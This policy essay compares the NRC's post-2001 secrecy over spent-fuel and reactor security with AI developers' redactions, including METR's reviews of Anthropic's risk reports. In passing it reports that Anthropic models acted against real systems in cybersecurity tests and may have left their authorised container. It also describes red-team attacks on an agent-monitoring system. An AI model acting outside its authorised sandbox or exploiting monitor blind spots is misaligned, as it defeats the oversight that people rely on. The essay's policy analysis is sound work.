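Congress asked how risky the pools were, whether dry casks were better, whether some cask designs were better than others, and what terrorists could do with the fuel, including using it in a dirty bomb. The Academies appointed 15 people under Louis Lanzerotti, a geophysicist. They included a former NRC division director and specialists in ballistics, heat transfer and terrorism, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC and the Department of Homeland Security paid for the study.

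The panel met six times between February and June 2004, mostly in closed session because the briefings were classified. Some members also visited four American plants and two German storage sites. Because it had six months to finish, the panel mainly checked other people's analyses and did little analysis of its own. Most of the NRC's studies of attacks on spent fuel were unfinished, so the panel had to rely on presentations by the people doing them. It did not look closely at how guards would respond to an attack or at what its proposed remedies would cost. It briefed Congress and the agencies on its classified report on 15 July 2004.

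### What the panel found about pool fires

The panel judged that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible. Pools have less structural protection than a reactor core and typically hold several times as much of the longer-lived radioactive material. The panel agreed unanimously that if an attack drained a pool, even partly, the zirconium tubes around the fuel could catch fire and release large amounts of radioactive material. The danger depended on each plant's design, so the panel wanted the NRC to analyse the plants individually.

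The panel also recommended two quick precautions. Owners could rearrange the fuel so that the hottest assemblies were not all together, which the panel thought every plant could probably do quickly and at little cost. They could also install water sprays that would keep working after an attack had wrecked the pool or its building, although the panel wanted the NRC to weigh the cost first.

The panel was more cautious about dry casks. Casks need no pumps, and they divide the fuel among many strong containers, so one attack can reach less of it. But newly discharged fuel must spend about five years in water before going into a cask. According to the National Academies' *Summary for Congress*, the panel thought that a decision to move fuel sooner needed more engineering analysis and a cost-benefit study.

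The panel and the NRC disagreed most about which attacks to study. The panel used "maximum credible scenarios", the worst attacks of each kind that were physically realistic, and accepted that some would take great skill or luck. The NRC used "reference scenarios", based on past attacks or on its own judgement of what terrorists might try. It thought the panel's method wasted effort and could confuse the public about the real risk. But both agreed that nobody could usefully calculate the probability of an attack. That makes it hard to justify excluding a physically possible attack as unlikely, though the NRC could reasonably argue that it had to set priorities.

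### Nine months without a public version

Congress had also asked for an unclassified summary. According to an internal NRC timeline, *NAS Spent Fuel Study Milestones* (Dean, 2005), there was no official deadline, but the summary was understood to be due around January 2005. The Academies sent the NRC a draft in November 2004, but they could not agree on what to release. An NRC official told Wald that the problem was "aggregation", a form of the mosaic argument. The official said that the draft contained no secret facts, but that a reader could piece together something useful from it.

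In March 2005 the Academies took the unusual step of sending their version directly to members of Congress. A few days later, on 14 March, the NRC (2005) sent six committee chairmen its own report on the study and made most of that report public. The public could therefore read the NRC's rebuttal three weeks before the panel's findings.

In the covering letter, Diaz wrote that the panel had "identified some scenarios that are unreasonable" and that some of its recommendations lacked a sound technical basis. As an example, he cited a finding that moving fuel from pools to dry storage earlier "would be prudent". But the actual finding, which the NRC reprinted in the enclosure, was only that the NRC might decide, after studying each plant, that earlier moves would be prudent at some of them. Von Hippel, who had reviewed the study for the Academies, found the NRC's description peculiar because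 he thought the panel had not gone nearly far enough in urging dry storage.

A second discrepancy, harder to notice, concerned security improvements. The panel found in its public report that plants had improved their security since 2001, but that the NRC had not given it enough information to judge whether the improvements protected spent fuel. In its enclosure, the NRC quoted only the first half of this finding and commented that it had pursued such improvements aggressively. The panel reworded some findings for the public version, so it may have added the second half later. Elsewhere in the enclosure, the NRC acknowledged that the panel had complained of missing information.

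William Colglazier, the Academies' executive officer, told Wald that the NRC's account was "an incomplete and, consequently, less than accurate description" of the report. One of the panel's members and two of its reviewers agreed with him, but they could not explain why, because the report was still classified at the NRC's insistence. In this kind of dispute, the agency can publicly describe the secret conclusions of cleared reviewers, who would break the law by quoting them in reply.

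The deadlock then ended quickly. On 22 March the commissioners ordered a task force on withholding information and had the staff review the report again. The staff sent the Academies the results on 29 March, and the two sides met and agreed the next day. Diaz reported the agreement to Representative David Price in a letter expressing regret for the delay. Two House members had written to the NRC about the report since February, and this pressure probably helped. The Academies released the public version on 6 April.

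The public version contains all the findings and recommendations, some slightly reworded, but omits details that might help terrorists exploit a weakness. Diaz (2005) told Representative Nita Lowey in May that the report kept "the vast majority" of the version the NRC reviewed. If so, the NRC delayed the whole report for months over a small part of it.

The NRC may have had a stronger reason than aggregation. On 1 April Daniel Dorman, of its security office, told colleagues that the revised report "no longer contains Safeguards Information" (Hayden, *Public Release of NAS Report on Spent Fuel*, 2005). This implies that the staff thought the earlier draft did contain SGI, which the agency must protect by law. But the NRC was also treating some of the panel's conclusions as secret. In March it had moved one finding, evidently about pool fires judging from its comments, into a classified attachment.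 Three weeks later the public could read the panel's conclusion that a pool fire might release large amounts of radioactive material.

### Who decides what a reviewer may publish

The NRC's General Counsel told the new task force not to call papers "classified" when they were only SGI or Official Use Only (Cyr, 2005, *Establishment of Task Force to Consider FOIA Issues*). The commissioners wanted to know what the agency should learn from the dispute.

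Cyr and Reyes reported in May 2005 that the NRC had funded the study through a grant, with a standard security clause that nobody had adapted to a study meant to produce both a secret and a public report. The task force recommended that future agreements settle in advance who controls publication. An agreement could give one side the final decision, require both to agree, or send disagreements to a mediator such as the Justice Department. It could also let the NRC withhold payment from a reviewer who broke the terms.

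Clear terms would help both sides, and a mediator would be an improvement, because in 2004 only the NRC could rule on its own objections. But an agreement that gave the NRC the final word and penalized the reviewer financially for disobeying would make the reviewer dependent on the agency under review. The task force listed these options without choosing among them.

### What the NRC changed

The NRC maintained that it had been improving the security of spent fuel independently of the study, and the dates of its actions partly support this. In February 2002 it ordered reactor owners to prepare ways of keeping the pools cool after large fires or explosions. In July 2004, the month of the classified report, it advised them to consider further measures, including rearranging the fuel. In February 2005 it issued more detailed guidance, told owners to reply by 31 May, and gave them until 31 August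 to carry out the measures that suited their plants.

Congress acted on the classified report before the public saw any of it. In the conference report on the NRC's 2005 budget, which became law in December 2004, the negotiators wrote that they expected the NRC to respond to the study by improving its analyses, including models of specific sites. The NRC planned to finish studies of individual plants by mid-2006. It also redid some heat calculations with more detailed methods the panel had suggested, and reported that the new calculations confirmed its earlier results.

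The NRC rejected other advice. It refused to require owners to wait longer after a shutdown before moving fuel to the pool, because it considered the several days already needed to prepare the reactor long enough. It thought some of the further analyses the panel wanted went beyond what it needed for its decisions. It also found no need to move fuel into casks sooner.

Secret review probably influenced the NRC, chiefly because the reviewers reported to people who controlled the agency's budget. It is impossible to say how much the NRC would have done anyway, since it was already advising the rearrangement of fuel, which was the panel's most practical recommendation.

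Critics later objected to the NRC staff's proposed decision on spent fuel storage, partly because the staff had dismissed the panel's public recommendations with little explanation. The staff replied that the critics were ignoring the basic fact that most of the information on the agency's studies and the owners' actions was secret. That may have been true, but it gave critics nothing they could test.

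### Clearance without access

The panel members had clearances, but the NRC declined to give them detailed briefings on security procedures for spent fuel. They also could not get information on the design basis threat, which guards must be able to defeat. Members of the commission met the panel on 24 January 2005 and accepted that it needed more information. The extra documents were sent on 18 February, seven months after the classified report. The panel still wrote in the public version of its report that it could not judge whether the security procedures were effective, and it recommended an assessment by a body independent of the NRC and the industry.

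The NRC agreed that independent assessment was desirable but said it already had independent reviewers, including its own inspector general, two of its standing advisory committees, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of these, only GAO meets the panel's definition of independence.

Secrecy also kept apart engineers working on the same problem. Sandia National Laboratories, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, working for the industry, were both modelling aircraft crashes into nuclear plants. The institute could not see Sandia's physical tests, which would have helped it check its models. When the institute finished its work, the NRC declared it SGI, and some of the analysts who had produced the results could no longer read them. Several NRC staff told the panel privately that they found the restrictions frustrating.

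The panel concluded that secrecy was slowing the work of protecting spent fuel. It agreed that nobody should publish information that would help a terrorist, but thought the NRC could tell the public in general terms which threats it was considering and what it was doing about them. It also thought outside analysts could improve the technical work. An intervenor could have made most of the members' complaints, which suggests that a security clearance helps less than it seems to if the agency still decides who needs to know what.

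The NRC improved access for the industry by arranging clearances for three to five people at each reactor site and preparing redacted versions of its cask studies for the manufacturers.

A second Academies panel, on the transport of nuclear waste, reported in February 2006 that it could not examine security because the information it needed was classified or otherwise restricted. It called for a separate independent study, according to Environmental Protection's *Nuclear Waste Transport Considered Safe; Challenges Remain* (2006). After a newspaper reported that the NRC had refused to share the data, William Brach, who ran the NRC's spent fuel office, wrote to the editor. He said the Academies had chosen the panel to study safety, and when it added security to its task, only four of the 15 members had the right clearances. He said those four got whatever they needed. But they could not discuss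 it with the other eleven, so the panel as a whole had no basis for a conclusion. A review of this kind therefore needs reviewers who are cleared before the work begins.

### Security inspections and mock attacks

The public could once do a little of this checking itself. The NRC's reactor oversight process rates each plant using inspection findings and performance figures from its owner, and the ratings originally covered security as well as safety. According to UCS (2008), the agency considered around 1999 whether publishing the security results would help saboteurs and decided that they posed no undue risk. It reviewed the question again after the website shutdown and reached the same conclusion.

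The commissioners reversed this in March 2004, after Diaz raised the subject in a memo in November 2003. The index of internal records in NRC's *FOIA/PA-2004-0336* (2005) lists both documents. The NRC (2004) announced in a revised press release dated 13 September that it would stop publishing the security results. It also withdrew the manuals that told inspectors how to examine a plant's physical protection.

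The NRC explained that terrorists could use even colour-coded ratings to pick out plants with weaknesses. This is plausible, since ratings do help to compare targets. But the agency expected owners to fix any serious weakness promptly, or to compensate for it in the meantime, so a rating published weeks later would often have described a problem that no longer existed. The NRC could have delayed the ratings, as Reyes did with the details of broken equipment in the daily status reports.

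In April 2006 the commissioners restored part of what they had removed. *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* (Smith, 2006) reports that the agency would publish the covering letters of future security inspection reports. Readers would learn whether inspectors had found a problem and, if so, that the owner had corrected it or taken steps to compensate, but not what the problem was. The NRC's web page *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors* still cites a 2004 decision on security findings and performance figures.

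The commissioners also ordered an annual public summary, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to begin in 2006. The July 2008 edition covered 199 inspections with 122 findings, according to Environmental Protection's *Nuclear Regulators Make Annual Security Report Available to Public* (2008). The NRC rated 117 of the findings as having very low security significance and five as having low to moderate significance.

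Those figures are reassuring if the inspectors' ratings are sound, but outsiders cannot check the ratings. In 2003 GAO found that inspectors often minimised the significance of security problems by recording them as "non-cited violations", according to EHS Today. The NRC had revised its inspections by 2008, so the criticism may no longer have applied.

The mock attacks are the best test of a plant's guards. The NRC now runs them at each site at least once every three years, with a trained team of attackers and laser equipment that registers hits. Until 2001 the public files held reports on the 1990s exercises, but the later summaries are much less informative. POGO's *Public Comment* (2008) criticized the report to Congress for not naming the plants or stating how many findings each one had, so a Westchester County resident worried about Indian Point would learn nothing about that plant from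 it.

Naming a plant right after its guards lost a mock attack would be reckless. The case for naming it a year later, once inspectors had confirmed the repairs, is much stronger. The NRC already names individual plants in its letters when inspectors find something wrong.

### What Congress and the auditors can see

Members of Congress can see far more. They received the panel's classified report and the secret attachment to the NRC's rebuttal, and there is an SGI version of the annual security summary that covers the plants handling weapons-grade uranium. Section 147 protects the committees' access to SGI, but members still had to know what to ask for. Markey (2005), in *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel*, said on the day the spent fuel report came out that his earlier request to the inspector general covered information kept from members of Congress and their staffs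 as well as from the public. He also planned to offer an amendment to put the panel's recommendations into law.

GAO's work shows that cleared auditors can publish criticism of the NRC without revealing how to get past any plant's guards. Its staff examined the NRC's inspection programme and watched a mock attack in January 2005. In April 2006, Wells told a House subcommittee that the plants had upgraded their security but that the NRC needed a better process for revising the design basis threat (*Nuclear Power*, 2006). GAO could make this public because its criticism concerned how the NRC worked, which readers can understand without knowing a plant's layout. It could not tell people whether their own plant was safe, and its 2003 audit did not try to assess individual plants.

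An inspector general has access to the agency's internal information, but works on its premises and chooses what to investigate. A list of the NRC inspector general's reports includes a January 2004 audit called *Audit of NRC's Protection of Safeguards Information*, a title that suggests more concern with leaks than with overuse of the label. When Criscione later asked the inspector general about misuse of security stamps, he became the subject of the investigation, according to Lochbaum.

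To find out how often the NRC wrongly withholds documents, auditors would have to judge each paper in a sample of those withheld, as the Information Security Oversight Office did for the National Archives in 2006. Nobody seems to have done this for the NRC's unclassified papers. The nearest equivalent is the batch of fire-protection papers in which Lochbaum found no redactions in 2014. They were not a random sample, since the staff had expected most such papers to be harmless, so the error rate for layout drawings or security reports is probably much lower.

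### Whether oversight declined after 2001

No published figure appears to isolate the effect of secrecy on reactor oversight. Obvious measures, such as the number of hearing requests, would be misleading, because requests depend on how many licences companies apply for and how hard it is to get a hearing. The NRC's legal opinion allowing more informal hearings dates from 1999, so a fall in requests after 2001 could have had causes unrelated to terrorism.

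FOIA refusals are no better as a measure. They could rise because people began to request papers that the NRC used to publish, or fall because people did not know which papers existed, as with the fire-protection files.

Security findings cannot be compared across the period. The NRC introduced a new inspection programme in February 2004 and within months stopped publishing the results for each plant. A later change in the number of findings could reflect better guards, different inspections or more lenient ratings.

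The Nuclear Fuel Services order of 2007 is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Residents could not contest it while it was secret, and the agency received six hearing requests after publishing it. National newspapers had covered the uranium spill by then, so an ordinary order would probably have drawn fewer requests.

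## What the nuclear record implies for secrecy about AI developers

People in Erwin eventually read the order about their local fuel plant because a public agency held it and Congress could put pressure on that agency. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold nearly all of their own files. They withhold part of the contents on security grounds, and lawmakers have only recently begun to regulate how they do so. The NRC's experience can guide those lawmakers only as far as the two industries are alike.

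### The rules on withholding

California was the first American state to act, with a 2025 law known as SB 53. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would copy to steal it. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

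The developer redacts these documents itself. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The section gives nobody a right to inspect the originals. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, could presumably demand them in an investigation, but a reader who doubts a redaction cannot appeal it.

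The duty to explain redactions also seems easy to get around. Much of what the law requires is a summary, and a company can leave an awkward result out without redacting anything. The main safeguard is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to do so, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months.

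All of these papers are exempt from California's public-records law, as are employees' whistleblower reports. State officials may pass incident reports to legislators, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. The California Office of Emergency Services must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report that anonymises and aggregates the incidents. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. Under a similar anonymity rule, the NRC could not have named the Erwin plant in its 2007 report to Congress.

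New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Amendments agreed at the signing also create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's regulator receives more information. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice on how to meet them. Signatories give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. Officials must keep the full text confidential.

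### What Anthropic showed METR

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) read much of what it keeps from the public. METR is an outside nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's.

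By then METR and Anthropic had worked together for a year. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reports are the company's own assessments of how its models might cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore judge the redactions as well as the argument, although it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. METR worked from an unredacted text again in March 2026 for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

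METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed a section of a company's report on AI that speeds up AI research. It drew on a version of the report that included five passages withheld from the public, an internal review of the report, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. In May 2026 METR stated publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's sample and framing made it weak evidence. A reviewer who had read the private papers could therefore disagree with the company in public, which the NRC had made very hard for the National Academies' panel on spent fuel.

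Redactions mattered little in two 2026 reviews of AI developers. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but the company cut nothing.

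METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, progress could become too fast for people to check. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still received more access than it expected.

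METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement).

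Anthropic then used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have been published otherwise.

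Legislators have had less success than METR. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December on the grounds that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but thought this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence.

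Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, instead asked for logs. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour, but he objected that no one outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. Other people can use the logs of a break-in to repeat it, so Anthropic could easily have defended redacting them. But Casar also asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, and an attacker would learn very little from that number. Anthropic published its own assessment of the incidents later in September.

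The table sets these arrangements beside Section 147, the 1980 provision behind Safeguards Information.

| | Section 147 | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | Anthropic's terms with METR in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Listed details of how companies guard nuclear material and vital equipment | Anything in the documents that the law makes a developer publish | Safety frameworks and model reports | Any non-public information in METR's text |
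| What harm must someone show? | A significant adverse effect, through a significantly higher likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage | Redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with a law | Weaker safeguards, or exposure of sensitive commercial information | None, if the information is not public |
| Who decides? | The NRC, within limits that Congress set | The developer | The developer | Anthropic |
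| Who can review? | Federal judges; the responsible committees of Congress can also see the information | Nobody routinely | The AI Office, which can read the full text | METR, which can disclose whether the redactions affected its findings |

The NRC has to find a particular danger before it can use Section 147, and a judge can examine the finding. Under SB 53, the company judges what it needs to protect, and a trade secret is enough on its own, although the law's word "necessary" sounds close to Section 147's "minimum restrictions." Even this rule probably does not cover the November assessment, because it applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and METR published the assessment itself.

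### The argument from the nuclear record

The argument for limiting this kind of secrecy by analogy with reactors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some information about frontier developers would help thieves or attackers.
2. In the nuclear case, loosely bounded secrecy also covered safety problems.
3. Frontier developers resemble reactor licensees in the ways that matter.
4. Secrecy about frontier developers therefore needs similar limits.

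Neither Byrne nor Casar mentions reactors, and their requests do not depend on the comparison with nuclear secrecy. If the comparison holds, the nuclear record adds evidence of what can happen over years when the people who hold the information also decide who may see it.

### What would help an attacker

A developer's security arrangements are at least as sensitive as a reactor's, because copying a model's weights is enough to obtain the model, whereas a thief with a plant's alarm layout still has to get past the guards.

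METR's list includes a three-week exercise in early 2026 in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, found more. Publishing such weaknesses before they are repaired would be as reckless as naming a nuclear plant the day after its guards lost a mock attack. Because AI models learn from public text, a detailed description of a blind spot could also reach the agents whose misbehavior these systems are meant to catch, a danger that reactors do not pose.

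Sharing secrets with a reviewer creates a second place to steal them from. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

So the premise is true of weights, security measures and weaknesses a company has not yet fixed. It does not obviously cover what Anthropic removed in November, because the company's stated concern was that other AI developers would speed up, and that concern needs a separate justification.

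### What loose secrecy covered

The NRC's Official Use Only marking kept residents from learning about a uranium spill at Erwin that could have killed a worker. For years, the agency also marked its doubts about Oconee's flood defences as security-related. Both cases involved looser labels that are not subject to the limits of Section 147.

Reporters and critics pursued these cases because they looked bad, so the share of withheld papers that concealed a safety problem could be very small. Secrecy also did not clearly delay the repairs at Oconee. The cases support a narrower claim, that a label tends to spread to papers it was never meant for when officials can apply it without showing any particular harm and outsiders cannot see what they have labelled. The commissioners took three years to discover that this had happened with their own policy at Erwin.

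The nearest AI equivalent so far concerns the wording of one estimate. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The unpublished text, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

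A reader of the public version could easily have thought the company was more certain than it was. The uncertainty mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. METR agreed, though, that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

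This is a much smaller discrepancy than the one at Oconee, where the NRC privately told the licensee that it had not shown the plant to be adequately protected. It came to light within about three months because METR had read both versions and could write about the difference. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

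### How far developers resemble licensees

In both the nuclear and AI industries, a company knows more than anyone else about a hazard that would mostly affect other people, and documents describing that hazard can also help someone do harm. But the industries differ in several ways, some of which weaken the analogy considerably.

No American licensing agency holds a frontier AI developer's full file. The documents the public lost access to after 2001 were in an agency's files, and people got some of them back by suing the agency, sending it FOIA requests or persuading members of Congress to write to it. A developer in California sends officials incident reports and summaries, and FOIA does not cover the papers that a private company keeps to itself.

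Copying Section 147 into AI law would therefore achieve little, because its limits all bind an agency that has the documents. That is no reason for developers to have fewer limits. The residents of Erwin could not object to papers they did not know existed, and the public is in the same position with most of what happens inside an AI company. The European arrangement is closer to the nuclear one because the AI Office can read the full reports, but the European public has no equivalent of the NRC's old library.

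Nuclear licensees could ask the NRC to withhold what they had submitted, but the agency made the decision. Anthropic builds its models, assesses their risk and itself chooses what to redact from its papers. The NRC had some reason to hide its own slowness. A developer may have the same motive, and it also has customers and investors to think about.

Much of the NRC's excessive secrecy, at Erwin and over fire protection, came from staff who did not read what they were withholding. Anthropic, by contrast, went through a particular text and removed specific passages. It also knows better than any official would which technical details a competitor or a thief could use. Careless over-withholding may therefore be rarer in AI, but self-interested over-withholding is probably a bigger risk.

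The terms of the November assessment also avoided a problem with the National Academies study, in which the panel could not respond to the NRC's public description of the panel's secret findings. METR had the right to disclose any redactions that its findings depended on, and it published a week after its access ended. But these terms came from an agreement between a company and a reviewer it had invited, and they changed even within 2026. In October, Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review of another part of the same risk report.

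A reviewer who can report a redaction still cannot show anyone what was redacted. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so a second team might reach a different conclusion. In 2007, Duke and the NRC's staff both estimated how likely the Jocassee Dam was to fail. Their figures differed by a factor of about thirteen, and outsiders learned a lot from comparing them. METR published a single assessment, and White's letter leaves others with little means of checking it.

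Competition is a further difference, and probably the hardest to deal with. Frontier developers compete on their methods, so almost any informative fact about how a leading company makes progress is useful to its competitors, whereas a utility gains almost nothing by learning where another keeps its diesel generators. Byrne took Anthropic's reason as a sign that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. White reminded him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly called for companies to "pace the frontier". Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast has a public-spirited reason not to help other developers go faster. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one explains a given cut.

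The public-spirited reason for secrecy still has the same weakness as the NRC's useful-to-an-adversary standard, because nearly any fact about AI research could speed up a rival a little. Under a test as strict as Section 147's, a developer would have to estimate how much time a rival would save and consider whether the rival could learn the same thing from published research or from people who change jobs.

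Such a test would probably protect details of how a company trains its models, which would help a competitor a great deal and tell most citizens little. It would give less protection to overall measurements, such as how much faster the models are improving, and Anthropic did let METR publish its main estimate. The analysis of bottlenecks poses a dilemma similar to that of the drawing of a plant's emergency generators. Competitors could use the analysis to decide where to focus their effort, while everyone else could use it to judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue.

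Knowledge of AI methods may also be dangerous in itself. If so, the closer nuclear parallel is classified Restricted Data on weapon design, not Safeguards Information. Some writers think advanced AI methods deserve similar treatment.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies were guarding their technical secrets far too loosely. He cited a case from 1940, when Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and lost time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose treating powerful AI like nuclear weapons and trying to stop its spread. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable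 models is already widespread, and that society would do better to become more resilient.

Neither Aschenbrenner's view nor Narayanan and Kapoor's supports letting developers alone decide what to keep secret. If Aschenbrenner is right, Section 147 is too lenient a model for some of what METR saw, and the case for publishing that material is weak. But the strictest nuclear secrecy has always come with government control, and a weapons laboratory does not decide for itself what Congress may read. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many redactions protect less than the companies suppose, much as RAND found with most of the federal databases that agencies took offline.

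Finally, facts about AI go out of date much faster than facts about nuclear plants. Duke's 1983 flood estimate was still relevant in 2012 because the dam and the reactors were still there. METR's review of 5 November covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. If the company was improving its models at twice the earlier pace, those sixteen weeks brought roughly as much progress as thirty-two weeks had before.

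A technical detail that would help an AI developer's rival today may be common knowledge in a year, so the reason for withholding it expires sooner than the reason for hiding a nuclear plant's layout. But disclosure also has to come sooner to be useful. An incident from January 2026 would first appear in California's annual report in January 2027, without the company's name, and by then the model involved might have been replaced more than once. A short delay, like the one the NRC used for equipment details in its daily reactor reports, would suit such information better.

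### Limits that could carry over

The differences are too large to justify copying Section 147 for AI developers. The nuclear record does support some narrower limits on a company's own redactions. None is current law in California, and each is an inference from the nuclear cases that an AI company could reasonably dispute.

Developers could be required to state the reason for each redaction. An agency that answers a FOIA request normally has to mark which exemption justifies each deletion. SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but a developer could meet this requirement with one sentence about trade secrets and security for a whole document. Separate labels would show readers how much a company withheld to stop attackers and how much to stay ahead of competitors. Labeling would take little effort, although a company could still choose whichever label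 looked better when both applied.

Legislators could also list a few facts that no developer may withhold. Congress made an exception of this kind to secrecy for the routes and quantities of spent fuel shipments. One such fact could be whether a company has crossed one of its own danger thresholds, and Anthropic has already published that information voluntarily. Another could be that an incident has happened, and at which company. Naming the company would conflict with California's anonymised reports, and defenders of those reports could argue that companies report incidents more readily when nobody will name them. That argument is serious, but weaker where reporting is compulsory, as it is in California.

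Byrne's letter bears most directly on one limit to secrecy, access for legislators. Section 147's exception for congressional committees is an imperfect parallel, because it binds a government agency and benefits a legislature that controls the agency's budget. Byrne is asking a private American company to give its secrets to a foreign parliament, whose committees can formally demand papers but have little practical means of enforcing a demand. A congressional committee with a subpoena would be a closer equivalent, and Mowshowitz recommends this, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Casar's letters were not backed by a subpoena.

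Anthropic could answer that committees leak documents. The unredacted study of dam failures reached Greenpeace in 2012, within weeks of Criscione's disclosures to congressional offices, although nobody has shown that any of those offices passed it on. A committee could reduce the risk by reading the unredacted report under supervision and keeping no copy. It would still learn whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion.

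Redactions could also expire. SB 53 makes developers keep the originals for five years but does not require them to release anything afterwards. The rules for Safeguards Information don't set a release date either. In AI, a review after a year or so would take staff time but would probably free a good deal of training data that had lost its commercial value. It would come too late to help anyone oversee the models in question, but it would let researchers check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

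A practical objection to all of these limits is that a company may open fewer of its files if it learns that doing so leads to demands from committees and calls for subpoenas. Anthropic drew criticism for its redactions because it had invited a reviewer in, and METR's list shows no comparable study of how far AI is speeding up research at any other company. Reactor owners could not respond by disclosing less, because the law required them to file their reports.

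A legal duty to admit reviewers would remove the problem, but so far companies have accepted only a voluntary version. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. California's law requires large developers to describe how they approach outside assessments of catastrophic risk, but does not specify what an assessor must be allowed to see.
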